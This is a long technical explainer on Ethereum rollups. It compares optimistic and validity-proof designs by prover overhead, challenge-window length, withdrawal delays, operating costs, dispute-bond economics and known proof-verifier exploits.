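Long traces don't fit in a computer's memory. a16z crypto estimated that a program running for one second on a laptop could turn into 100 billion gates, and that some provers would need tens or hundreds of terabytes of memory to handle them. Provers therefore cut the trace into segments and prove them on separate machines at the same time.

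Provers can then merge the proofs of separate segments, because checking a proof is itself a short computation. In this technique, called recursion, a prover runs the checking program on two proofs and produces a new proof that it accepted both. With 1,024 segments, the first round of merging leaves 512 proofs, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The merging program must also check that each segment begins in the state where the previous one ended. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could join valid proofs of unrelated computations.

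Only the last proof has to be small, so a rollup can tune FRI for fast proving with large proofs on the segments, then for slower proving with a small proof at the end. Some provers also wrap the final STARK in a Groth16 proof, an option that RISC Zero's zkVM offers according to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024). The contract then checks only 128 bytes, but it relies on Groth16's secret setup and elliptic curve.

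Recursion is simplest when all the proofs have the same shape. But the tables in a zkVM vary in height from segment to segment, and every combination of heights might need its own checking circuit. *Jagged Polynomial Commitments* (Hemo, Jue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to pack the tables together so that the circuit depends only on their total area.

### Why proving costs so much more than running

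The a16z crypto analysis splits prover overhead into two factors. Evaluating a program as a circuit takes F times as much computation as running it, and proving the circuit takes B times as much as evaluating it. In 2022 both factors could be around 1,000, so the total overhead could be a million or more. At that overhead, proving one second of laptop computation took at least 11 days on a single processor core. *A technical FAQ on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design*, also from a16z crypto, later put the overhead of the zkVM Jolt at roughly 50,000. Provers have improved a great deal since, though the overhead still has the same causes. According to Kadianakis, by December 2025 zkVMs could prove 99% of Ethereum's blocks in under ten seconds on the intended hardware.

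Field arithmetic adds to the work of making a validity proof. A processor multiplies two 64-bit numbers with one instruction, but a 256-bit field element fills four 64-bit words. Multiplying two such elements takes 16 word multiplications, and reducing the product modulo the prime takes another 20. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 40 to 100 processor cycles. The rollup Linea is moving from a 252-bit field to a 31-bit one to reduce this work. Small fields don't remove all of it, because the random points still need an extension field. When each extension-field element consists of four small numbers, multiplying two elements takes about nine small multiplications.

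The prover also has to commit to values that an ordinary program would overwrite. In 2022, StarkWare's prover recorded 51 columns for each step of its purpose-built machine, Cairo, and stretched each column to between 16 and 32 times its length before hashing, which produced at least 816 field elements per step. Elliptic-curve commitments avoid the stretching, but *Chapter 21* of the open textbook estimates that one curve exponentiation takes roughly 3,000 field multiplications. Provers reduce the average by processing many values together.

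In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) argues that the fastest provers commit to as little as possible and rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover show that a polynomial's values at, say, 2²⁰ points add up to a claimed total. Each round halves the number of terms by replacing one variable with a random number, so after 20 rounds Bob needs the polynomial's value at only one random point. Jolt works this way. The commitments now take so little computation that, on a trace of a billion cycles, Jolt spends 65 to 70% of its time on sum-checks, according to Dao and colleagues.

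Hashing takes an especially large amount of computation to prove. Functions such as SHA-256 and Keccak, the one Ethereum uses, rotate and combine individual bits. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, but a prover may need a separate field element for each bit. In one encoding, a run of Keccak's core function involves 98,304 bits, or 12 KiB. Stored as field elements, these bits take up about 3 MiB in a 254-bit field and 372 KiB even in a 31-bit field. Many zkVMs give hashing its own specialised table. Some use hash functions designed for field arithmetic, but a program that reads Ethereum's existing state still has to compute Keccak.

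Some operations are easier to check than to carry out. To prove that 100 divided by 7 is 14 with remainder 2, the prover supplies 14 and 2, and the circuit checks that 14 × 7 + 2 = 100 and that 2 is less than 7. Matrix multiplication and a few other highly structured computations have special proofs with far lower overhead.

### What is left for the referee

Bob's work hardly grows with the length of the computation. In the doubling example he had to evaluate x(x − 1)(x − 2), and for a million steps that product would have a million factors. Real systems avoid this by placing the trace values at the powers of a number g for which gⁿ = 1, where n is the number of rows. The product then simplifies to xⁿ − 1, which Bob can compute with 20 squarings and one subtraction when n = 2²⁰.

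Apart from that, Bob checks a fixed set of equations at a random point and verifies the values Alice gave him. With FRI, a longer trace adds a few folds and makes the chains of hashes slightly longer. With Groth16, his work depends on the size of the public claim, not the length of the trace. In 2022, checking a PLONK proof on Ethereum used about 290,000 gas, the equivalent of 14 simple transfers, while checking StarkWare's hash-based proofs used about 5 million.

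## How long it takes until a result is final

Suppose Dana wants to move $1,000 from a rollup back to Ethereum. An Ethereum contract holds her money and will release it only when the state root that records her withdrawal is final. In *What is the difference between a ZK rollup and an Optimistic rollup?*, Seidl puts the wait at seven days for optimistic rollups and minutes to hours for validity rollups. However, at least one large validity rollup now takes more than a day.

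In an optimistic rollup, Dana waits for Alice to post a root that covers her withdrawal, then for the challenge window to close. If someone objects, the dispute may add time, but each side's clock limits how much. If each side has seven days, an attacker who uses all of his time can drag out the dispute for a week, plus the time the honest side needs for its own moves. In BoLD, a true claim also keeps the time it has built up, so a late objection doesn't reset it to zero.

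### Why the window lasts a week

According to *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post by L2BEAT, which monitors rollups, the biggest misconception about challenge periods is that they are long because bisection takes many rounds. A full dispute on Arbitrum or Optimism takes about 70 moves, and the honest side makes 35 of them. According to one reply to the post, one of these 35 moves needs up to three hours of computing, and each of the others usually takes less than five minutes. The honest side therefore needs about six hours in all, so a one-round dispute would save only part of a day.

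The rest of the week protects against censorship, which here means keeping a challenge off the base chain. If more than half of Ethereum's validators collude, they can refuse to build on any block that contains the challenge, and the chain will grow without it. They could delay an ordinary payment in the same way, but they couldn't steal from an ordinary account because they can't forge the owner's signature. An optimistic rollup is more exposed because its contract accepts any root that isn't successfully challenged before the window closes. The colluding validators could post a false root, block every challenge until then, and withdraw other people's money.

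To stop them, the people who run Ethereum's software would have to agree on a fork, a new version of the chain that excludes the censoring validators. L2BEAT allows the following time:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | People notice the censorship |
| Days 2 to 6 | They agree on a fork, write the software and activate it |
| Day 7 | The honest side completes the dispute |

This timetable is largely guesswork. L2BEAT knows of no detailed plan for such a fork. An emergency fork in 2016 took six days, which fits the timetable. But the fork after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, took nearly a month, according to another reply to L2BEAT's post. The attackers could also repeat the censorship after the fork.

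Attackers can also run out the honest side's clock by delaying its moves instead of blocking them completely. If the honest side has a seven-day clock and 35 moves to make, delaying each move by about five hours is enough. Defenders would need to recognise this pattern within the first day too, even though every transaction eventually got through.

The number of rounds matters if a rollup's designers rule out majority attacks and plan only for weaker censorship. Suppose colluders can keep the challenger's transactions out of 99% of blocks but not the rest. The chance that a transaction is still waiting after n blocks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 917 blocks, or about three hours at Ethereum's rate of one block every 12 seconds. If each move takes three hours, a 35-move dispute takes about four and a half days, whereas a one-move dispute takes three hours. L2BEAT expects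 that FOCIL, an Ethereum upgrade that lets several validators demand the inclusion of a transaction, could shorten the safe period to a couple of days under these assumptions.

L2BEAT also rates rollups by how much control their operators have given up. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum challenge window from seven days to five for Stage 1 rollups, where a committee can still change the contracts immediately. Users of these rollups already depend on the committee, and L2BEAT considers a majority attack less likely than a misbehaving committee, so it saw little reason to require protection from a majority attack.

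One of the five days covers bribery. To keep a challenge out for a day, an attacker must outbid the challenger in each of about 7,200 blocks. An attacker with $100 billion can offer only about $14 million per block, so a challenger who pays more than that gets through. That is a lot of money for a volunteer, but a rollup with billions of dollars at stake can afford it. The other four days cover network failures. They are eight times as long as the worst failure Ethereum has experienced, which L2BEAT takes to be 12 hours. For Stage 2, where the committee may intervene only over bugs that someone can prove on the base chain, the minimum is still seven days.

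The challenge window on Arbitrum's main chain lasts about 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum. L2BEAT says the length is odd because the developers mistakenly assumed that Ethereum would add a block every 13 seconds, while it now adds one every 12.

### What takes time in a validity rollup

Colluding validators can delay a validity proof, but they can't make the contract accept a false root, so a validity rollup needs no challenge window. Making the proof and getting it onto Ethereum still takes time. The table shows the steps for ZKsync Era, a validity rollup developed by the company Matter Labs. The times come from ZKsync's *Finality* and *Withdrawal delay*, except for the precautionary wait, which comes from L2BEAT's *ZKsync Era*.

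| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Collect transactions into a batch | a few minutes |
| Post the batch and wait for Ethereum to finalise it | about 13 minutes |
| Generate the proof | about an hour |
| Wait as a precaution | at least one day after posting |
| Group batches for the final step | sometimes another one to two hours |

These times overlap, so the total is a little over a day. Almost all of it is the precautionary wait, in case the proof system has a bug. Without it, an attacker who found a bug could empty the rollup before anyone noticed. During the wait, the ZKsync team looks for unusually large withdrawals and other anomalies, and a committee can freeze the system.

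ZKsync cut this wait from 21 hours to 3 in early 2025, but in October 2026 Era's administrators raised it to a day. According to L2BEAT's records, Era normally completes a state update about every 57 minutes but completed none for 21 hours and 32 minutes on 7 and 8 October. Raising the minimum age of a batch by 21 hours would cause a gap of almost exactly that length.

The precautionary wait begins when the operator posts the batch, and the proof is normally ready long before the wait ends. A faster prover would therefore not shorten Dana's wait, even if it could prove an Ethereum block in ten seconds. Other steps mattered more when the wait was three hours. At the time, bxpana, a member of the Matter Labs team, warned that three hours was only a minimum and that withdrawals from less active chains could take 11 hours.

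Some of the delay in validity rollups comes from operators waiting to save money. Checking a proof on Ethereum costs about the same for a large batch as for a small one, so collecting more transactions in each batch lowers the cost per transaction. *Analyzing and Benchmarking ZK-Rollups* identifies this trade-off between low cost and fast finality.

Starknet, for example, produces a block every 1.5 seconds, according to L2BEAT's *Starknet*. StarkWare then proves the blocks and merges the proofs in several rounds. The final proof goes to Ethereum, and then an approved operator updates the state root. StarkWare says a proof usually takes ten minutes or less to generate. In May 2023, however, Starknet submitted proofs only every ten hours, as Donno reported, and planned to submit them more often as traffic grew.

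The crypto company Eco says a validity rollup's proof is typically verified 1 to 24 hours after the batch is posted. Users can't always rely on the usual time, because operators sometimes depart from their normal posting schedules. L2BEAT's *Liveness* tracks these departures separately from the time to finality. Over 30 days in autumn 2026, Starknet and Scroll kept to their schedules 100% of the time, ZKsync Era 97% and Linea 90%.

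### Who has to wait

Dana has to wait because the contract can't run the rollup's program. Carol can run it, so she doesn't have to wait for a challenge window or a proof. Once Ethereum has finalised the batch, nobody can change the transactions or their order, so Carol can compute the correct root herself and check whether Alice's matches.

Many users act even earlier. According to *FAMULET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), wallets usually display a result as soon as the rollup has processed the transaction. Services that move assets between chains typically wait until the base chain has accepted the result. Both kinds of rollup have these two stages, which Linea's *Finality design* calls application-level and settlement finality. Someone who only trades within a rollup may never notice the week-long window.

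Anyone who acts on the early result is trusting the rollup's operator not to change it before the data reach Ethereum. Starknet had an outage in January 2026 and reversed 18 minutes of its history, even though it uses validity proofs.

### Advancing the money for a fee

Carol can earn money from knowing the answer early by becoming a liquidity provider. Dana gives her $1,000 on the rollup, and Carol pays Dana $999 from money she already has on Ethereum. Carol then makes the slow withdrawal herself and collects the $1,000 a week later.

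If Carol could have earned 5% a year on her money elsewhere, lending it for a week costs her about 96 cents. A real fee also has to cover two risks. Even if Carol computed the right root, she could lose money if a bug or a successful attack led the contract to accept a wrong one, and she would have to wait longer if someone froze withdrawals. Dana has already been paid and no longer bears either risk.

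This works for dollars or ether because one unit is as good as another. StarkWare points out that it doesn't work for non-fungible tokens, each of which is unique. Carol can't hand Dana a particular digital artwork on Ethereum while the contract still holds it, so Dana has to wait.

### The price of waiting

Suppose liquidity providers advance $10 million every day. With a seven-day wait, they always have seven days' worth of loans outstanding, or $70 million. At 5% a year, that costs them $3.5 million. A shorter wait reduces the cost in proportion:

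| Wait | Money tied up | Yearly cost at 5% | Cost per $1,000 moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $70 million | $3.5 million | 96 cents |
| 1 day | $10 million | $500,000 | 14 cents |
| 1 hour | about $417,000 | about $21,000 | 0.6 cents |

Base, the largest rollup, now has a withdrawal route that takes roughly a day, according to Brooks (2026) in *Base Azul Adds ZK Proofs to Ethereum Withdrawal Design*.

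These figures apply to the net flow of money out of the rollup. If other people are moving dollars onto the rollup, Carol can swap the dollars she received from Dana for theirs and skip the slow withdrawal.

Even with a seven-day wait, the charge is small, at 96 cents per $1,000. A sudden rise in demand is harder to handle. Suppose the providers have $70 million and users want to move $30 million in one day. Only $10 million comes back to the providers that day, so they must turn people away or raise their fees until some users decide to wait. To advance $30 million every day, they would need $210 million with a seven-day wait, but only $30 million with a one-day wait.

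### Do long waits push users to riskier bridges?

In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin argued that the long wait also makes users less safe. In comments quoted in Blockworks' *ZK proofs hitting escape velocity*, he called the windows "simply far too long for people" and said they encouraged the use of bridges with "unacceptable trust assumptions". A bridge is any service that moves assets between chains. Unlike Carol, who lends only her own money, the bridges he had in mind rely on a group of key-holders who can release locked money as soon as enough of them sign. This is fast, but if enough of them collude, or a thief gets enough of their keys, they can take everything the bridge holds. The rollup's fraud proofs don't prevent this, because the bridge doesn't wait for them.

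Buterin wanted rollups to use validity proofs to cut withdrawal times to an hour. Later, operators could merge the proofs from many rollups and submit one combined proof in every 12-second slot. Steven Goldfeder, co-founder of the company that builds Arbitrum, told Blockworks that validity rollups did not yet match optimistic ones on speed, cost and maturity. Like Buterin, L2BEAT wants users to rely less on outside bridges, and its *Stage 1 update* invites optimistic rollups to consider validity proofs partly for that reason.

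It is hard to tell how much this incentive affects what users do. L2BEAT's *Summary* for November 2026 lists the share of each rollup's value that depends on additional trust assumptions, a category that includes more than fast bridges. The share is 35% on Base and 41% on Arbitrum's main chain. Among validity rollups, it ranges from 0% on Lighter, a rollup built for a single application, to 65% on Linea, whereas it should be consistently lower if the week-long wait were the main cause.

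## What each design costs to run

Besides the wait, an optimistic rollup requires someone to pay for Carol's computer and for any disputes. In a validity rollup, the largest extra cost is Alice's proof.

Suppose running the program once costs c. In a challenge-only design, m watchers re-run it, a dispute happens with probability q and costs P, and W is the price of the extra waiting. Each claim then costs

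c + mc + qP + W

If Alice proves every claim instead, let k be the prover overhead, V the cost of verifying a proof on the base chain, and n the number of claims that share one proof. Each claim costs

c + kc + V/n

V should include any proving work that Alice does once per batch, such as compressing a STARK into a smaller proof, which *Analyzing and Benchmarking ZK-Rollups* also treats as a possible fixed cost. Both totals contain Alice's own run, so proving everything is cheaper when

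k < m + (qP + W − V/n) / c

Suppose a run costs $1 and there are ten watchers. One claim in 1,000 leads to a dispute that costs $500, waiting costs $5 per claim, and each claim's share of the verification cost is 50 cents. The two designs then cost the same at a proving overhead of 15. At an overhead of 1,000, proving every claim would cost about 60 times as much as relying on challenges.

W depends on how much money is waiting, and c on how much computing the program needs. A rollup moves a lot of money with fairly little computing, so proving can be worthwhile even at a high overhead. For a long computation with little money waiting on it, the last term is close to zero, and the overhead has to fall to roughly the number of watchers before proving is worthwhile.

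People who compare the two designs usually leave out the cost of the watchers' re-runs. The rollup's operator doesn't pay for them, so they don't appear in its accounts. Some re-runs add no cost, because an exchange may run the rollup's software for its own purposes and would notice fraud anyway. But any machine that runs only to look for fraud adds to the cost of an optimistic design.

### An estimate for Arbitrum

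In 2025, Shoup compared the costs of the two designs for Arbitrum's main chain, Arbitrum One. He estimated that if nobody challenges, the only expense beyond posting claims is the interest lost on one bond, about $16 a year, while proving everything could cost up to $14 million a year. Shoup has a stake in the answer because he helped design BoLD, and he published the estimate on Arbitrum's own research forum, but he gives all his inputs.

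Shoup started from the average cost of proving an Ethereum block in April 2025, which was $0.088. He assumed that an Ethereum block contains 15 million gas and that Arbitrum One processes 7 million gas per second. At that rate, an hour of Arbitrum transactions uses as much gas as 1,680 Ethereum blocks and would cost about $150 to prove. Arbitrum also runs programs written for Stylus, an extension that allows much more computation per unit of gas, so Shoup multiplied the estimate by ten to be safe, giving about $1,500.

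Verifying the proof takes another 300,000 gas, which costs $60 at Shoup's assumed prices of 100 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and $2,000 per ether. He rounded the total up to 0.8 ether, or $1,600, an hour, which is $14 million a year. Because one proof covers the whole hour, verification costs less than half a cent for each of Arbitrum's 14,400 blocks.

The $16 is 5% interest on a bond of 0.16 ether, or $320. The bond can be this small because Shoup assumed his own design, in which a defender facing many false claims can prove the whole hour's transactions once instead of fighting every dispute.

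These two figures make the gap look larger than it is. Nearly $12 million of the $14 million comes from the tenfold safety factor. The $16 excludes the cost of the watchers and of the seven-day delay, which Shoup names as the drawback of relying on challenges but doesn't price. In a later forum reply, he reported that users withdrew an average of about 270 ether an hour from Arbitrum One over one week. At that rate, a seven-day wait ties up about 45,000 ether, which costs $4.5 million a year at 5% interest and $2,000 per ether.

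### The fall in proving costs

Shoup's $0.088 was soon out of date. Ethproofs (2025), an Ethereum Foundation team that tracks proofs of Ethereum's blocks, reported in December 2025 that the cost per proof had fallen from $1.69 to under a cent during the year. Sun (2025) reported in *OpenVM is live on EthProofs* that in October a proof from the zkVM OpenVM took an average of 2.5 minutes and cost less than 3 cents on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

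Summarizing the year for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis reported that proving time had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and costs had fallen 45-fold. On the intended hardware, which costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under ten seconds. Gold (2025) had set these limits in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* so that people could run provers at home. She chose ten seconds because data can take about 1.5 of the 12 seconds between blocks to spread across the network.

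The exact drop in costs is unclear. Ethproofs gives a 15-fold drop in one part of its review, but the prices it lists work out to a drop of more than 160-fold. It warns that its dollar figures relied on outdated cloud prices and on assumptions nobody could verify, and it planned to compare provers by electricity use instead. A prover that runs four RTX 5090 cards for five seconds at their rated 575 watts each uses about 0.003 kilowatt-hours, which costs a small fraction of a cent.

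In 2025, Succinct used 200 RTX 4090 graphics cards to prove 93% of 10,000 Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Later that year, it needed only 16 of the newer RTX 5090s to prove 99.7% of a smaller sample within the same time per block, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*.

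By July 2026, OpenVM 2.1 Preview took an average of 5.0 seconds to prove an Ethereum block on four RTX 5090 graphics cards and finished 99% of 7,200 blocks within 9.7 seconds, according to Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026). In October, ZKsync's prover, Airbender Prime, used a single RTX PRO 6000, a more powerful workstation card, to prove 99% of 7,200 consecutive blocks within ten seconds and all of them within 12, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026). Two years earlier, Nehab and colleagues had written that proving a computation an ordinary laptop handles comfortably would require a supercomputer.

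An Ethereum Foundation engineer is also testing OpenVM on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. The trial uses 16 RTX 5090 GPUs, eight for each of two programs that process Ethereum's transactions. It had produced more than 36,000 proofs by late October, each in six or seven seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). The engineer says validators should still re-run transactions themselves for now.

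Faster proofs cost more because they use more card time. OpenVM 2.1 Preview takes 2.4 seconds per block on 16 cards, or 38 seconds of card time, and 5.0 seconds on four cards, or 20 seconds of card time. A rollup operator that can wait the extra 2.6 seconds therefore pays about half as much per block.

### The estimate at late-2026 prices

Shoup's calculation can be redone with OpenVM's 20 seconds of card time. If renting an RTX 5090 costs $1 an hour, proving an Ethereum block costs about 0.56 cents. The $1 rate is a reasonable assumption, since the October 2025 figures imply at most 72 cents an hour for the older RTX 4090. Ethereum's blocks have also grown. Their limit is now 60 million gas, and they contain about half that on average. If Arbitrum's traffic is the same as in Shoup's estimate, an hour of its transactions uses as much gas as 840 average Ethereum blocks.

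The price of gas has fallen even more than the price of proving. The median gas price was 0.062 gwei on 26 November 2026 (CoinLab, *Ethereum gas fees explained*, 2026), and ether closed at $1,328 on 5 December (24/7 Wall St., *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026*, 2026).

| | Shoup's 2025 inputs | Late-2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one Ethereum block | 8.8 cents | 0.56 cents |
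| Proving an hour of Arbitrum One | $148 | $4.67 |
| Verifying that proof | $60 | 2.5 cents |
| Yearly cost without the safety factor | $1.8 million | $41,000 |
| Yearly cost with the safety factor | $14 million | $410,000 |

The new totals could easily be too low. Sun advises against using the preview version in production, and the production version, OpenVM 2.0, needs 62 seconds of card time per block on 16 cards, which would raise the yearly cost to between $130,000 and $1.3 million. The tenfold factor for Stylus is still a guess, but Arbitrum's developers should be able to replace it with a measurement, because Arbitrum has since proved real blocks from its main chain and Stylus programs also work in the prover.

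Gas prices also vary widely. Ethereum's weekly fee revenue fell 88% in four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026). If gas returned to 100 gwei while ether stayed at $1,328, verification alone would cost about $350,000 a year.

Even so, proving no longer looks expensive compared with the costs that Shoup left out. With ether at $1,328, the seven-day wait for his 270 ether an hour costs about $3 million a year. Cutting the wait to one day would save about $2.6 million, twice the highest of the new proving estimates. Ten watchers each paying $300 a month for a server would spend $36,000 a year, almost as much as the lowest proving estimate.

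The estimated saving from a shorter wait is less certain than the proving cost, because it is based on one week of withdrawals and ignores any deposits that would offset them. Since the operator pays for proofs while users bear the cost of waiting, an operator might sensibly keep the challenge window even if proofs would lower their combined costs.

### What an attack costs the defenders

In the model, P is the cost of one dispute, but an attacker with enough money can start thousands at once. The honest party recovers her costs only if she can afford to continue until she wins, so it matters how much money she needs available.

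Shoup worked this out for a single-level version of BoLD that, like Dave, ends each dispute with a validity proof. If each claim needs a bond B, an attacker with a budget of T can post T/B false claims. The defender pays P to defeat each one and also posts her own bond, so she needs at most

(T/B) · P + B

A higher bond B means fewer false claims but ties up more of the defender's own money. In total she needs B + TP/B. The two terms always multiply to TP, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at B = √(TP), where she needs 2√(TP).

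Shoup put the cost of a dispute at about 1.3 ether, for 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each and one proof verification, at a gas price of 100 gwei. Against an attacker with 3 million ether, the best bond is about 2,000 ether and the defender needs about 4,000. The defender would need ten times as much against an attacker with 100 times the ether. Most of the gas is spent writing new data to Ethereum's storage. Playing the disputes as separate one-against-one matches would avoid much of this, cutting the cost of a dispute to about 0.08 ether and the defender's total to about 1,000 ether.

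The designers don't know T in advance, so Shoup also analyses a bond that rises with each claim: P for the first, 2P for the second, and so on. N false claims then cost the attacker about N²P/2. The defender may need about 40% more than with the ideal fixed bond, but the bond stays small when nobody attacks.

Designers can't safely base a fixed bond on today's gas price. At 0.062 gwei, the formula gives a bond of about 50 ether for the current version of the disputes, which would let the same attacker post 60,000 false claims. Fighting them all would take about 800 billion gas, nearly four days of Ethereum's total gas use at the current average rate, so the gas price would rise long before the defender finished.

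In Dave, the defender's costs grow only with the logarithm of T. Under the settings that Nehab and colleagues recommend, each claim has at most three opponents per round, and a match costs less than 0.05 ether in gas. A dispute takes up to 21 rounds against one false claim and about 47 against a million, so the defender's expenses rise only from about 3 ether to 7. Each of the million claims needs a 3-ether bond, so the attacker loses 3 million ether.

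Nehab and colleagues, who developed Dave at the company Cartesi, compare what an honest party needs against an attack of this size:

| Procedure | Bond (ether) | Other expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Knockout tournament, single-level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, single-level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three-level | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The last row describes three-level BoLD, Arbitrum's current system. The defender needs roughly a seventh of whatever the attacker spends, so the defender's requirement grows in proportion to the attacker's spending rather than with its square root. Shoup considers it unfair to compare Dave with three-level BoLD, because only Dave relies on validity proofs.

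Shoup also objects that delaying Dave is too cheap. Even in a faster variant that Nehab and colleagues propose, one false claim with a 3-ether bond can delay a result by an extra 42 hours without any censorship. If users were trying to withdraw all of the roughly 1 million ether then in Arbitrum One's bridge, they would lose about 200 ether in interest. In reply to a reader, Shoup calculated that the loss under more typical conditions would be only 1.4 ether, less than the attacker's bond. But an attacker who timed the false claim to delay a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether could cause a loss of 24 ether. Withdrawals of that size had happened a couple of times in the previous 90 days.

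The defender can avoid most of these disputes by proving the correct result outright. In the design behind Shoup's $16 estimate, she disputes false claims one by one until there have been about ten, then proves all of the hour's transactions, which costs at most 0.8 ether. She never needs more than 1.8 ether, including her bond, however large the attacker's budget.

If Alice proves every claim, false claims cost her nothing, but an attacker can still raise her costs by submitting transactions that use little gas and take a long time to prove. A rollup that charges for these transactions by gas alone has to cover the extra proving cost itself. Ethproofs planned to collect real examples by flagging any block that several of the most reliable provers fail to prove within eight seconds.

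## What must hold for each design to be safe and keep working

Making attacks expensive protects a rollup only while its other assumptions hold. If one of them fails, a thief may be able to take Dana's money, or Dana may be unable to withdraw it:

| What must hold | If it fails in an optimistic rollup | If it fails in a validity rollup |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks or proves each claim | With no watcher, a false root can become final | With no prover, withdrawals stop |
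| The data are public | A false root can become final | Users may be unable to withdraw |
| The base chain admits transactions in time | A false root can become final | Withdrawals are late |
| The contract enforces the right rules | A false root can survive a dispute | A false root can pass the proof check |
| The cryptography is sound | A cheat can win a dispute with forged Merkle proofs | A cheat can forge a proof for any root |
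| The people who can change the contract are honest | They can take the money | They can take the money |

Missing participants, hidden data and a blocked base chain can lead to theft in an optimistic rollup, but they only delay or block withdrawals in a validity rollup. Errors in the rules or the cryptography are dangerous in both, but they can cause harm faster in a validity rollup because the contract can accept a false root as soon as it has checked the false proof.

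### One working watcher in every window

An optimistic rollup needs at least one honest challenger in every challenge window. The challenger must run the right program, have enough money for bonds and fees, and get their moves onto Ethereum before their time runs out.

Suppose five people watch a rollup, and each has a 10% chance of being out of action during a given window. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five are out at once is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But watchers who run the same software can fail together. If a shared bug has a 1% chance of stopping everyone, the chance that nobody is watching is at least 1%, and adding a hundred watchers with the same software would barely lower it. Ye and colleagues see this shared risk as a weakness of Arbitrum and Optimism, because everyone in a dispute has to use the same approved program.

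Watchers also earn nothing from challenges when nobody submits a false claim. If a server costs Carol $70 a week and catching a false claim pays $7,000, she has to catch about one every 100 weeks to break even. The more fraud she deters, the less she earns. The rollup therefore has to pay its watchers or rely on people who would watch anyway, such as an exchange with its own money at stake.

Provers don't have to be honest, because they can't prove a false claim if the proof system is sound. If a rollup has five independent provers and each is down 10% of the time, there is again a 1 in 100,000 chance that none is working at a given moment. But such an outage only delays the rollup, which can start clearing the backlog as soon as one prover returns.

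### What happens when a false proof passes

If the proof system has a flaw, someone may get the contract to accept a false root. Kadianakis warns that a forger could "mint tokens from nothing, rewrite state, steal funds". Carol might notice within minutes by re-running the published transactions, but a contract that relies only on validity proofs gives her no way to object. If the rollup publishes only state changes, she can't re-run the transactions from the data on Ethereum.

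The first two known exploits of live proof verifiers happened in early 2026, according to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*. They affected Veil, a service for private payments, and Foom, a lottery. Both used Groth16, whose setup publishes four numbers, α, β, γ and δ, in disguised form. A proof consists of three more disguised numbers, A, B and C. The contract computes a value X from the public claim and uses pairings to check that

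A · B = α · β + X · γ + C · δ

Normally, a cheat can't choose C to cancel the term containing X, because she doesn't know how γ relates to δ. But the setup software starts with both equal to 1 as placeholders and randomises δ in the last step, which both projects had skipped. A cheat could therefore copy α and β from the contract, use them as A and B, and set C = −X. The equation becomes

α · β = α · β + X − X

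which is true for every claim. An attacker emptied Veil's pool with 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether, all in one transaction. Foom had about $1.4 million at risk, but well-meaning hackers withdrew nearly all of it before a thief could. Neither project was a rollup, though a rollup that made the same mistake could lose its money just as quickly.

Other flaws involve the hash that replaces Bob's random questions. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems, including Jolt, did not always include the public claim in this hash. Suppose one of the checks is 4 + r · y = 34, where y is the claimed output and r is the random number derived from the hash. If the hash includes y, changing y also changes r. If y is left out, Alice can learn r first and then choose a y that passes the check. For example, if r is 3, she can claim that y is 10. According to OtterSec, an attacker could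 use the flaw to prove mathematically impossible statements.

A sound zkVM can also run a faulty program. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a bug that zkSecurity's AI auditor found in OpenVM's pairing library. The library accepted a helper value from the prover without checking it fully, so a dishonest prover could make any pairing check succeed. OpenVM would then correctly prove that the program had accepted, say, a forged Groth16 proof. The developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

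Scroll, a working validity rollup, learned on 3 November 2026 of a flaw in its verifier and registered a repaired verifier on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). The company says that nobody exploited the flaw and that "enforced batch mode", a fallback that lets outsiders submit batches and proofs if the operator stops, never opened during that time. Presumably, then, only Scroll's own operator could have used the flaw. The fallback protects users from a missing operator, but if it had opened before the repair, an outsider might have been able to use the flaw to steal funds.

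Developers sometimes have to stop a service to keep its money safe. In June 2025, zkSecurity found a flaw in Solana's system for confidential transfers that could have let attackers manipulate transfers undetected. The developers disabled the affected parts.

### How much work a forgery takes

With enough attempts, an attacker can forge a proof even if the proof system has no bugs. For hash-based proofs, the number of attempts needed depends partly on how often each of FRI's spot checks catches cheating.

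Suppose Alice evaluates her polynomials at 16 times as many points as the trace has rows. FRI mixes these columns using random multipliers. If a column differs from every low-degree polynomial at many points, almost every mixture should too, at about as many points. Mathematicians have proved this property, called a proximity gap, for differences at up to about 1 − √(1/16), or three-quarters, of the points. A cheat then passes each spot check with probability about 1/4, so each check adds 2 bits of security.

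Many designers assumed that the gap extended to differences at almost 15/16 of the points. A cheat would then pass each check with probability about 1/16, so each check would add 4 bits of security. Under this conjecture, 25 checks give 100 bits, while the proven result requires 50 checks, which makes the proof longer.

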